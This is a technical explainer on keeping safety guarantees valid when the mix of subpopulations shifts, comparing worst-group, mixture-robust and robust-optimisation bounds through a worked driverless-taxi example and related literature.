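# Safety guarantees that hold when the mix of subpopulations changes: worst-group and mixture-robust predicates

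## How an average safety bound depends on the mix of subpopulations

A safety requirement for an automated system often limits how frequently the system may fail. Engineers measure or prove a failure rate averaged over all the cases they consider, and call the system safe if that rate is below the limit. The average depends on how often the system fails in each kind of case and on the proportion of each kind, which can change after release even if the system doesn't. For example, a driverless taxi that handles snow badly will fail more often in a snowy winter than in a mild one. A mixture-robust guarantee is a bound on the average failure rate that holds for a range of proportions. A worst-group guarantee requires the bound to hold for each kind of case separately.

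Machine learning researchers call this problem subpopulation shift and study it mostly to improve accuracy for neglected groups. In safety work, the same arithmetic determines whether a certificate that held when it was issued still holds a year later.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that makes the problem easy to locate. The framework is meant to give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification. This evidence can be a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, where neither is available,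 an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work as a research area, under the heading of guaranteed safety by design.

In the formal version, the system is a policy π, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The model includes how often each kind of case comes up, and a proof about ψ(π, m) does not establish the value of ψ(π, m′) for any other model m′. Because the model can return more than one distribution,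 its builders can leave some of these frequencies unspecified and require the verifier to cover every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing so for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and legibly.

They acknowledge the dependence on the model. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to describe by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also show how to account for model error in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for ε = 0.001 and 100 steps. This bound is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, and forecasts of who will use a system, and where, rarely include such an estimate.

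Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example from testing. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. The assessment might then no longer hold, because the same car would face different encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that some such change will occur, because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

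Crash statistics from real fleets raise the same difficulty, because a crash rate per mile is an average over whichever miles the fleet drove. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 7.14 million miles that Waymo robotaxis drove without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) credits that comparison with counting miles as well as crashes, but holds that its validity still depends on geography, operating conditions and how the benchmark was constructed.

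The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues now has public funding. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), funds tools with which AI agents can write and check formal proofs, and since May 2026 it has concentrated its applications on cybersecurity. In the thesis *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, gives as one form of specification an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. She expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will then have to audit carefully. The assumed mix of cases should be audited too, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not the proportions in the model match those in the field.

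### Groups, weights and average risk

Suppose that the cases a system meets fall into groups, or subpopulations, that do not overlap. Write w_g for the share of cases in group g, so that the shares sum to one, and call the full list of shares w the mixture. The group risk R_g is the expected harm, or the probability of failure, within group g. The average risk under mixture w is then

R(w) = Σ_g w_g R_g.

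The nominal mixture, w⁰, is the mixture under which engineers tested or verified the system. A safety predicate is a statement about the system that must be true for the system to count as safe. The usual predicate is R(w⁰) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest acceptable risk.

The same invented example runs throughout. Groups A, B and C have nominal shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and failure rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.02, and the threshold is τ = 0.001. For the driverless taxi, the unit could be a trip and the three groups could be clear weather, rain and snow.

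| Group | Failure rate | Nominal share | Contribution to average | Share after shift | Contribution after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.000090 | 0.87 | 0.000087 |
| B | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.000040 | 0.08 | 0.000040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000400 | 0.05 | 0.001000 |
| All | | 1.00 | 0.000530 | 1.00 | 0.001127 |

At the nominal mixture, the average failure rate is 0.00053, and the system passes comfortably. It fails in about 53 of 100,000 cases, and 40 of those failures occur in group C, which supplies only 2,000 of the cases. If C grows to 5% of cases at A's expense, the average rises to about 0.00113 and the system fails the requirement, even though its behavior in each case is unchanged.

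Subtracting the two averages gives the size of the change:

R(w) − R(w⁰) = Σ_g (w_g − w⁰_g) R_g.

The differences in the shares sum to zero because any share one group gains, the others lose. If a share δ of all cases moves from A to C, the sum reduces to δ(R_C − R_A), here δ × 0.0199. The system starts 0.001 − 0.00053 = 0.00047 below the threshold, and 0.00047 / 0.0199 is about 0.0236. The system therefore violates the requirement once C's share has grown by about 2.4 percentage points, to about 4.4%.

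Moving cases from A to B raises the average much less than moving them from A to C, because the failure rates of A and B differ by only 0.0004, about a fiftieth of the gap between A and C. Even if every case in A became a case in B, the average would be 0.00089 and the system would still pass. A small group with a high failure rate dominates the sum because each percentage point it gains adds so many failures, however small its initial share. Its growth is also easy to overlook. The move from 2% to 5% multiplies C by two and a half but shrinks A by only a thirtieth, so someone watching the bulk of the traffic would notice very little.

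Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, turn the identity into a general bound. They measure the size of a shift by the total variation distance between the two mixtures, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, or the fraction of cases that has changed groups. The average risk can then change by at most

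total variation distance × (largest group risk − smallest group risk).

In the example, the bound is 0.03 × 0.0199 = 0.000597, which equals the actual change because every case that moved went from the safest group to the most dangerous one. For other shifts, Kim and colleagues multiply the bound by an alignment factor between −1 and 1, which is positive if the shift favours the riskier groups. Moving three percentage points from A to B would give a factor of about 0.02. If every group has the same risk, changing the mixture does not change the average risk.

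The example pairs the smallest share with the highest failure rate, and there is some reason to expect this pairing in systems that learn from data. Kim and colleagues ran simulations with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data, and tested it on four equally common groups. When two of the groups made up 90% of the training data, accuracy was about 66% averaged over the groups but about 31% in the worst group. They also analyse a stylised case with two groups, where a misleading feature agrees with the correct answer in the first group and contradicts it in the second. They prove that if training minimises the average loss, the second group's excess risk never decreases as the first group's share of the training data grows. This case is very simple, and rare groups don't always have high failure rates. But when a group's failure rate is high because it is rare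 in the training data, the group also has little weight in the average if evaluators test at the training proportions.

### Changes in the mix and changes within a group

The calculation so far holds each R_g fixed while the weights change. This is mixture shift, and it assumes that within each group, inputs and correct answers have the same joint distribution in deployment as in training, so only the groups' shares may differ. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, and *Change is Hard* (2023) also models both populations as mixtures of identical groups under different weights. In the taxi example, deployment may have a larger share of snowy trips than testing did, but those trips are assumed to resemble the snowy trips in the test.

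Often they will not. The snow may be deeper, or the taxis may move to a hillier town. A within-group shift of this kind alters the cases inside a group and can alter its group risk. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) gives drift over time and changes in demographics as causes, and adds a statistical one: a finite sample may misrepresent the group from the start. If R′_g denotes the new group risks, the full change in the average has two parts:

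Σ_g (w_g − w⁰_g) R_g + Σ_g w_g (R′_g − R_g).

The first sum is the effect of changing the mixture while holding the group risks at their old values, and the second is the effect of the within-group shift, computed with the new weights.

The average failure rate alone does not show whether snow has become more common or more hazardous. Suppose the shares stay at their nominal values, but the failure rate in group C, the snow group, rises from 0.02 to 0.05. With its share still at 0.02, group C contributes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the average. This is the same as when its share rose to 5% at the old failure rate, so the average is again 0.00113. The two changes call for different remedies, because a limit on each group's tested failure rate protects only against snow becoming more common. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025)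 therefore allows for both changes at once, with one level of uncertainty for the proportions and another for the distribution within each group.

Whether a shift is a mixture shift or a within-group shift also depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are types of road, the drivers who grow more aggressive around autonomous cars change conditions inside the groups and raise their risks. The same change is a mixture shift, which the identity covers, if encounters with aggressive drivers form their own group. Defining finer groups therefore turns some within-group shifts into mixture shifts, though any group may still contain subgroups that nobody has identified.

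Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in operation for signs that its world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. If the monitor can recognise which group a case belongs to, it can detect a mixture shift much earlier from the groups' shares than from failures. If C grows from 2% to 5% of cases, the expected number of C cases in 1,000 rises from 20 to 50, which is easy to notice. The expected number of failures rises only from about 0.5 to 1.1, which can't be distinguished from chance. A within-group shift doesn't change the shares, so the monitor has to wait for failures or examine the cases themselves.

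The two parts of the change can also have opposite signs. Suppose a software update cuts the failure rate in every group by a tenth, while C grows from 2% to 5% at A's expense. Failures per 100,000 trips then rise from 53 to about 101. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits Blyth, in 1972, with the explanation that the two averages use different weights. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that under any one mixture, a method that does better in every group must also do better on average. At the new shares, the old software would have failed about 113 times per 100,000 trips, so an operator who went back to it because the failure count had nearly doubled would add about eleven failures.

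## Requiring the bound for every plausible mixture

A taxi company can't predict exactly how many of next year's trips will fall on snowy days, but it can usually rule out some answers, such as half of them. The mixtures that it can't rule out form the plausible set, W. The mixture-robust predicate requires the average risk to stay within the threshold for all of them:

R(w) ≤ τ for every w in W.

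To check the predicate, engineers look for the mixture in W with the highest average risk and compare that risk with τ. The approach comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a field about finding decisions that do well under the worst distribution in a given set. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, W belongs in the world model. Enlarging W never makes the predicate easier to satisfy, because a system that passes for one set also passes for every subset of it.

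### From one mixture to all of them

If W contains only the nominal mixture w⁰, the predicate is the ordinary average bound. At the other extreme, W contains every possible mixture, including those in which all cases come from a single group. Let R_max be the largest group risk. The shares are never negative and sum to one, so for any mixture

R(w) = Σ_g w_g R_g ≤ Σ_g w_g R_max = R_max.

The mixture that consists entirely of the riskiest group reaches this bound, so the average risk is at most τ for every mixture exactly when R_max ≤ τ, which is the worst-group predicate. The possible mixtures form a simplex with one corner per group (a triangle when there are three groups), and a linear function on a simplex is largest at a corner. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this fact to replace a search over all mixtures with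 a comparison of group losses. The argument applies only when the overall risk is a weighted sum of fixed group risks, which rules out some common measures, such as precision.

The running example passes at the nominal mixture but fails the worst-group predicate by a factor of twenty, because group C's failure rate is 2%. Engineers would have to cut that rate to 0.1%, even if C could never make up more than a few per cent of trips. Most of the interesting sets are therefore those that contain more than the nominal mixture but not every possible mixture.

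Before choosing such a set, it helps to work out which mixtures are safe. Writing b and c for the shares of B and C, and giving the rest to A, turns R(w) ≤ 0.001 into

0.0004b + 0.0199c ≤ 0.0009.

The system passes if C stays below about 2.56% of cases and fails if C exceeds about 4.52%, however the other cases divide between A and B. Between those figures, the result depends on B's share. The boundary between passing and failing doesn't depend on W, so engineers can calculate it before examining the weather records or traffic logs that might be used to set the limits on W.

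### Limits on the shares

The simplest intermediate set puts a lower and an upper limit on each group's share. The worst mixture in this set can be found by starting every group at its lower limit, then giving the remaining share to the riskiest group until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next riskiest, and so on until the shares sum to one. No other mixture in the set has a higher average risk, because whenever a riskier group is below its upper limit and a less risky group is above its lower limit, moving share from the less risky group to the riskier one raises the average.

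Suppose that C can be at most 4% of cases and B at most 12%, with no other limits. The worst mixture has 4% in C, 12% in B and 84% in A, and its average risk is

0.04 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.0005 + 0.84 × 0.0001 = 0.000944.

The system passes narrowly. Most of the total comes from C, so the limit on C should be set most carefully. With C held at 4%, B could grow to 26% before the system failed. Setting a minimum share for safe groups also helps. If A always makes up at least 88% of cases, B can't reach 12% while C is at 4%, and the worst case falls to 0.000928.

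Contradictory limits make the predicate true of any system, however bad. Upper limits of 80%, 12% and 4%, for example, sum to 96%, so no mixture satisfies them. W is then empty, and a statement about every mixture in an empty set is automatically true. An automated check of the predicate should therefore first confirm that W contains at least one mixture, and preferably that it contains w⁰.

Capping each group at κ times its nominal share is a special case in which one number sets all the limits. With κ = 2, C can reach 4% and B 16%, and the worst case is 0.00096, which passes. With κ = 2.5, the limits are 5% and 20%, and the worst case is 0.001175, which fails. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applies such a cap to the topics in a body of text. It points out that a mixture satisfies the cap exactly when it could make up a fraction 1/κ of the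 nominal mixture, with some other mixture making up the rest. If the taxi company tested in two cities that each supplied half the trips, each city's own mixture lies within the cap for κ = 2, so the system would meet the requirement in either city alone, provided that its group risks are the same in both. A city that supplied only 40% of the test trips needs κ = 2.5, where the bound fails, so it has no such guarantee.

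Oren and colleagues cap the shares of topics rather than single sentences, because a worst case over arbitrary sentences would consist of the strangest ones. In the example, the same choice determines whether the system passes. Suppose 100,000 test trips produced 53 failures. If the worst half can consist of any trips, it contains all 53 failures in 50,000 trips, a rate of 0.00106, and the system fails. If the selection can depend only on a trip's group, the worst half has a rate of 0.00096 and the system passes. The group-based guarantee is weaker because it covers only changes in the shares of the named groups.

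In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) use a cap of this kind to evaluate a finished model. The user sets the subpopulation size and chooses which variables may change and which must keep their distribution. The method then estimates the model's loss on the worst subpopulation that meets those conditions. For a diagnostic model, the user can vary how often clinicians order a certain test while holding the patient population fixed. Without that restriction, the worst subpopulation for the model they studied also had a very different age distribution, so a hospital could have learned little from it about the effect of changing its testing practice. A taxi company could similarly hold its mix of routes fixed and vary only the weather.

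The cap is much older than machine learning. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019), in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, trace it to horse racing, where a bookmaker sells each bet at a fixed markup over its fair price. They note one weakness of this model, which is that the price of a bet falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely, although the bookmaker's costs don't. Similarly, a cap on shares leaves very rare groups almost no room to grow. A group with a nominal share of 0.01% can reach only 0.02% under κ = 2, though one week of bad weather might multiply its share by fifty. To fix the bookmaker's problem, Corsato and colleagues study adding a constant to the scaled probability, which would work for shares too.

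### Distance from the nominal mixture

Instead of limiting each group, one can limit how far the whole mixture moves. The set of mixtures within total variation distance r of w⁰ allows a fraction r of all cases to change groups. Its worst member takes that fraction from the safest group and gives it to the riskiest. The average risk then rises by the full amount that the bound of Kim and colleagues permits, to

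R(w⁰) + r(R_max − R_min),

where R_min is the smallest group risk. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence balls*, proves the mirror image of this result, for the lowest average instead of the highest. The formula holds until the safest group is empty, after which the next safest group starts to give up share. In the example, where A has plenty of cases to give, the system fails once r exceeds about 0.0236, the limit already found for moving cases from A to C. Definitions of the distance vary. In *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013), the radius is twice as large for the same set, so a figure copied from one convention into the other would halve or double the permitted shift.

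Total variation measures change in percentage points, regardless of how common a group was to begin with, so its radius is hard to compare with a cap. The worst mixture under κ = 2 has 80% of cases in A, 16% in B and 4% in C. It lies at a distance of 0.10 from the nominal mixture, and the system passes there. But a radius of 0.10 allows any tenth of the traffic to change groups, which is enough for C, the most dangerous group, to grow sixfold to 12% of cases. The average risk for that mixture is 0.00252, two and a half times the threshold.

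Contamination is a related model from robust statistics. It assumes that a fraction 1 − ρ of deployment follows the nominal mixture and that the rest follows some mixture v about which nothing is known:

w = (1 − ρ)w⁰ + ρv.

The worst v puts all its weight on the riskiest group, so the highest average risk is (1 − ρ)R(w⁰) + ρR_max. In the example, ρ = 0.02 gives 0.000919, slightly less than the 0.000928 for total variation at r = 0.02, because contamination takes share from every group in proportion, not just from the safest. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show that the total variation set of the same radius contains the contamination set and allows deleting low-risk cases and adding high-risk ones at the same time. They also cite an interpretation of ρ as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. For an operator, that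 might be the chance that the log used to obtain w⁰ describes the wrong season or the wrong customers.

Under contamination, the requirement is much harder to meet if v may include kinds of cases that nobody has tested. Without evidence about their failure rate, the only safe assumption is that they always fail. The system then breaks the requirement once they make up about 0.047% of deployment, or roughly one case in 2,100. If the loss has no upper limit, as with financial damage, the worst case can be infinite for any positive ρ. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using data to estimate a region that holds most of the probability. They allow contamination only inside that region and bound the remainder separately.

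Two other measures of distance are common in the literature. The chi-squared divergence adds up the squared changes in the shares, each divided by the nominal share. Adding two percentage points to C therefore costs four times as much as adding them to B, which is four times as common. For small radii δ, the worst case is R(w⁰) + σ√δ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group risks under the nominal mixture, about 0.0028 in the example. Because of the square root, even a very small radius adds noticeably to the risk, but doubling the addition takes four times the radius. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to nominal shares, and its worst mixture multiplies each nominal share by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's risk. To find the worst case, one minimises

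α log Σ_g w⁰_g exp(R_g/α) + αη

over positive values of α, where η is the radius. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for the lowest average.

Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence never give any share to a group that is absent from the nominal mixture, whereas sets based on total variation can, as the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains. If the test log contains no icy roads, no Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared set, however large, will include a deployment with icy roads. Capping each group's share at a multiple of its nominal share also excludes that deployment, since any multiple of zero is zero.

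For each kind of set, the table gives the setting at which the example just reaches the threshold. The formulas for total variation and chi-squared apply to small radii.

| Plausible set | Highest average risk | Setting at which the example reaches τ | C's share in the worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on shares, B at most 12% | Fill the riskiest groups first | C at most 4.28% | 4.28% |
| Cap at κ times nominal | The same, with limits κw⁰_g | κ = 2.09 | 4.19% |
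| Total variation | R(w⁰) + r(R_max − R_min) | r = 0.0236 | 4.36% |
| Contamination | (1 − ρ)R(w⁰) + ρR_max | ρ = 0.0241 | 4.37% |
| Chi-squared | R(w⁰) + σ√δ | δ = 0.0285 | 4.36% |
| Kullback–Leibler | Minimum over α, as above | η = 0.0107 | 4.36% |

The settings range from 0.01 to 2, but they all describe nearly the same event, in which C grows to a little over 4% of cases. When one group is far more dangerous than the others, a safety case should state how large that group can become under the chosen set. Readers can compare that figure with experience, while few people have an intuition for a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01. The choice of set matters more when there are several dangerous groups of different sizes, because the sets differ in how much each dangerous group can grow and whether they can grow together.

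### The worst case as an upper expectation

Statisticians studied the same quantity under another name long before machine learning researchers did. In the theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley set out systematically in 1991, a person who can't settle on one probability distribution may hold a closed, convex set of them, called a credal set. The upper expectation of a quantity is its highest expected value over the set. Chen and colleagues emphasise that this is the worst-case risk of distributionally robust optimisation. The theory also includes contamination, under the name linear-vacuous mixture. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) defines its lower form as a weighted sum of an ordinary expectation and the lowest possible value.

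Walley's theory interprets the upper expectation as a price. The upper probability of an event is the lowest price at which someone would sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays 1 whenever a taxi trip fails. If the mixture-robust predicate holds, the insurer can charge τ per trip and expect to at least break even under every mixture in W. If only the nominal bound holds, the insurer may lose money at that price after a snowy winter.

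Škulj (2016), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, lists the properties that characterise upper expectations, several of which are directly useful in safety work. An upper expectation never exceeds the largest value of the quantity, so a system that satisfies the worst-group predicate satisfies the mixture-robust predicate for every W. An upper expectation also never rises when a group's risk falls, so making the system safer in rain without changing it elsewhere can't break an existing guarantee, however the mixture changes within W.

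Upper expectations are also subadditive, meaning that the worst case for a sum is at most the sum of the worst cases. A team can therefore bound each harm separately over W, add the bounds and compare the total with a combined threshold. This check is sound but may be too pessimistic, because different mixtures may be worst for different harms. For example, collisions might happen mostly in snow, while the taxi strands passengers mostly in rain.

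Requiring a credal set to be convex does not change the worst case here. Any blend of two mixtures has an average risk between theirs, so adding all blends to W leaves the maximum the same. If a company has recorded its mixture in each of the past twelve months, it can compute the average risk for each one, and the highest of the twelve is an upper bound for every weighted combination of those mixtures. The bound does not extend to a month with a mixture more extreme than any on record.

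For limits on shares, Škulj gives two ways to compute the upper expectation. One is a linear programme, which the filling procedure above solves. The other is the Choquet integral, which begins with the risk of the safest group and adds each step up in risk, multiplied by the largest share that the groups above the step can have together. With limits of 4% on C and 12% on B, this gives

0.0001 + 0.0004 × 0.16 + 0.0195 × 0.04 = 0.000944,

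the same as before. The calculation uses only two facts about deployment, namely the largest possible share of C and the largest possible share of B and C combined. If rain and snow rarely have a bad season together, evidence for a limit on their combined share can lower the worst case without changing either separate limit.

### When some groups are harder than others

A serious objection to the worst-group predicate, and to a lesser degree to any predicate with a single τ, is that some groups are harder for every system. No driver is as safe in snow as on a dry road. A threshold strict enough to be meaningful in clear weather may be unachievable in snow, and one that is achievable in snow may be too lax everywhere else. A system that fails in exactly 0.1% of cases in every group would pass the worst-group predicate, which the system in the example fails. Yet at the nominal mixture it would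 fail about 100 times in 100,000 cases, compared with 53 for the example system. The example system remains safer until C exceeds about 4.4% of cases, assuming C's added share comes from A.

In medical data, a group can appear worst because its outcomes are harder to predict. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on the hospital records of 212,140 patients to predict outcomes including death in hospital. Death rates ranged from 0.6% for patients aged 30 to 45 to 4.1% for those aged 75 to 90, and with few exceptions the groups with more deaths had higher prediction loss. The model's ability to rank patients by risk, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was as low for patients aged 18 to 30 as for the oldest group, though few of the younger patients died and the estimate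 for them was imprecise. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing raw losses across groups with different outcome rates may not be meaningful. This warning applies less to a count of crashes or deaths that the system caused, because people suffer that harm whether or not anyone could have avoided it.

One reply is to give each group its own threshold and require R_g ≤ τ_g. A regulator could set each τ_g from the record of human drivers in the same conditions. The corner argument still applies, since the weighted sum of the differences R_g − τ_g is at most zero for every mixture exactly when each difference is. But the limit on the overall failure rate now changes with the mixture. Thresholds of 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.03 for A, B and C would allow an average of 0.00086 at the nominal mixture and about 0.00175 if C reached 5%. The system in the example would meet these thresholds but exceed 0.001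 overall in a snowy year. A developer who wants both competence in every condition and a fixed limit on total harm therefore has to keep the mixture-robust predicate alongside the separate thresholds.

Severity weights are appropriate when failures in different groups do different amounts of harm. If taxis drive slowly in snow and a failure there does a quarter of the usual damage, C's expected harm falls from 0.02 to 0.005, and C's share could grow to almost 18% of cases, with A's shrinking to match, before the average reached the threshold. The weights have to come from evidence about harm. In a worst-group predicate, dividing a group's risk by four has the same effect as multiplying its threshold by four, so a developer could excuse failures that are merely hard to prevent by giving them a low weight and presenting them as less harmful.

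Another reply is to measure a system's regret, or excess risk, in each group, which is its risk minus the lowest risk that any available system achieves there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example of why regret can be the better measure. The task is to estimate the mean of a quantity, with squared error as the loss. In one group the quantity is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible estimate there has a loss of 0.25. The only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

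| Candidate | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which gains 0.03 in the noisy group and gives up 0.21 in the other. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3. Oren and colleagues had the same problem with language models. When they minimised the worst topic's loss, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories, where further improvement might be impossible. They therefore used a simple model of word pairs to estimate the lowest loss achievable on each topic, and subtracted that estimate from the topic's loss.

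Minimising the largest regret can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which one candidate has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two groups, a second has losses just above 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. The third candidate raises the regrets of the first two in the first group to 0.5 and just above 0.5, and the minimax-regret rule picks the first candidate. Compared with the second candidate, the first has a far higher loss in the second group and only a negligibly lower loss in the first. Agarwal and Zhang agree that minimising the largest loss arguably makes the right choice here.

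The corner argument also holds for regret. At any mixture, the lowest risk a single system can achieve is at least the weighted sum of the lowest risks achievable in each group separately. The regret at that mixture is therefore at most the weighted sum of the group regrets, and the largest regret over all mixtures equals the largest group regret. Regret still depends on the mix used in training. In simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the worst-case regret of an estimate fitted to the pooled data rose substantially as the mix of groups changed, while three alternative estimates were less sensitive. Measuring regret also requires estimating the best achievable risk. The method in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this by maintaining a separate low-risk model for each group during training.

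A more basic defect of low regret as a safety predicate is that it sets no limit on harm. If the best available system fails on 1.95% of snowy trips, a taxi that fails on 2% has a regret of only 0.0005, even though it fails on one snowy trip in fifty. A limit on regret also becomes easier to meet as the available alternatives get worse. Regret is more useful for deciding what to do about a group that misses its threshold. High regret means engineers could fix the problem with known methods. If regret is low, they probably can't, so someone must either accept the risk openly by raising τ_g or keep the system out of those conditions.

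Excluding a group from the permitted domain of use is often the cleanest solution. If the taxi refuses to drive in snow, only A and B remain, the nominal average falls to about 0.00013, and the system satisfies the worst-group predicate for every mixture of the two. But passengers lose the service in snow, and those refused bear whatever risk comes with travelling some other way. The exclusion also depends on recognising snow, though the detector need not be perfect. If half of all requests come in snow, the taxi still meets the threshold for any split of its other trips between A and B, provided the detector misses no more than about 2.6% of the snowy requests and the trips it misses are no riskier than other snowy trips.

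The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues can help find groups that need this treatment, and they suggest giving users a description of any badly served subpopulation, as a kind of warning label. The method can't find groups whose conditions are missing from the data. In their example, nobody can reliably estimate how a model tested only on emergency-department records would perform in intensive care. Until someone tests such a group, its R_g is unknown, and any W that gives it more than a tiny share will fail the predicate.

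## Safety measures for which checking each group is not enough

The corner argument covers measures, such as the failure rate, that are weighted sums of fixed group values. Safety requirements often use other measures. For example, they may limit a monitor's false alarms or the average damage in the worst 1% of trips. With some of these measures, a system can meet the requirement in every group and still fail it on a blend of groups. Whether this can happen depends on how the measure varies with the weights w.

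### Ratios and quantiles

Suppose the taxi can hand a trip over to a human driver, and the requirement limits the failure rate among the trips it drives itself. For group g, let N_g be the probability that the taxi drives the trip and fails, and D_g the probability that it drives the trip at all. The rate under mixture w is

Σ_g w_g N_g / Σ_g w_g D_g.

This is not a weighted sum, because the weights also appear in the denominator. But as long as the taxi drives some trips, the denominator is positive, and multiplying by it turns the requirement that the ratio be at most τ into

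Σ_g w_g (N_g − τD_g) ≤ 0.

The left side is a weighted sum of fixed amounts, so the inequality holds for every mixture exactly when each group meets the original requirement on its own, N_g ≤ τD_g. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) uses the same step in a proof about ratios of linear functions. Such ratios include precision and, as *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) notes, the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of true cases found.

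The weights in such a ratio are shares of the trips the taxi drives, not of all requests. Suppose the taxi hands over half of all snowy trips (group C) and still fails on 2% of the snowy trips it drives. Snowy trips are then 2% of requests but only about 1% of driven trips, and the failure rate at the nominal mixture is 0.00033. Averaging the three group rates by request shares would give 0.00053, which is too high. C could grow to about 8.3% of requests at A's expense before the failure rate reached 0.001, compared with 4.4% without handovers.

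A ratio may be worst in the group with the fewest failures. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm before 90% of failures and on 1% of successful trips, whatever the weather. Its precision, the share of alarms that precede a failure, is about 65% in snow but under 1% in clear weather, because failures are rare there. A minimum precision is therefore hardest to meet in a mild winter, when the taxi is safest.

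Checking each group is also enough for quantiles. If the taxi stops within 40 metres on at least 99% of trips in every group, it does so on at least 99% of trips in any blend. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a quantile is neither convex nor concave in the weights, so convexity can't be what determines whether checking each group is enough. Checking each group is enough if every blend of two mixtures that meet the requirement also meets it. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proves the closely related property that blending two distributions with the same quantile leaves the quantile unchanged.

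A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 1% of trips are. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, compare it with the average over those worst cases. If a small fraction of cases, less than 1%, moves to an extreme loss, the quantile barely changes, but the tail average can rise by any amount. A statistician worried about faulty data may therefore prefer the quantile. In a safety requirement, its stability is usually a defect because the rare extreme loss may be a real accident.

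### Averages over the worst cases

The average loss over the worst fraction α of cases is called conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. An example shows how blending two groups affects it. Suppose every case in group 1 causes a loss of 1, while a case in group 2 causes a loss of 2 with probability 0.05 and no loss otherwise. With α = 0.1, the measure is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases.

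| Group 2's share of cases | Losses of 2 in the worst 10% | Losses of 1 | Losses of 0 | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.45 |
| 94.7% | 47% | 53% | 0% | 1.47 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

In each group alone, the mean loss over the worst 10% of cases is 1. Only 5% of cases in group 2 do any harm, so harmless cases fill half of its worst 10%. Adding cases from group 1 replaces those harmless cases with losses of 1, which raises the mean. With a threshold of 1.2, the system would pass in each group alone but fail whenever group 2 supplied between 40% and about 98% of cases.

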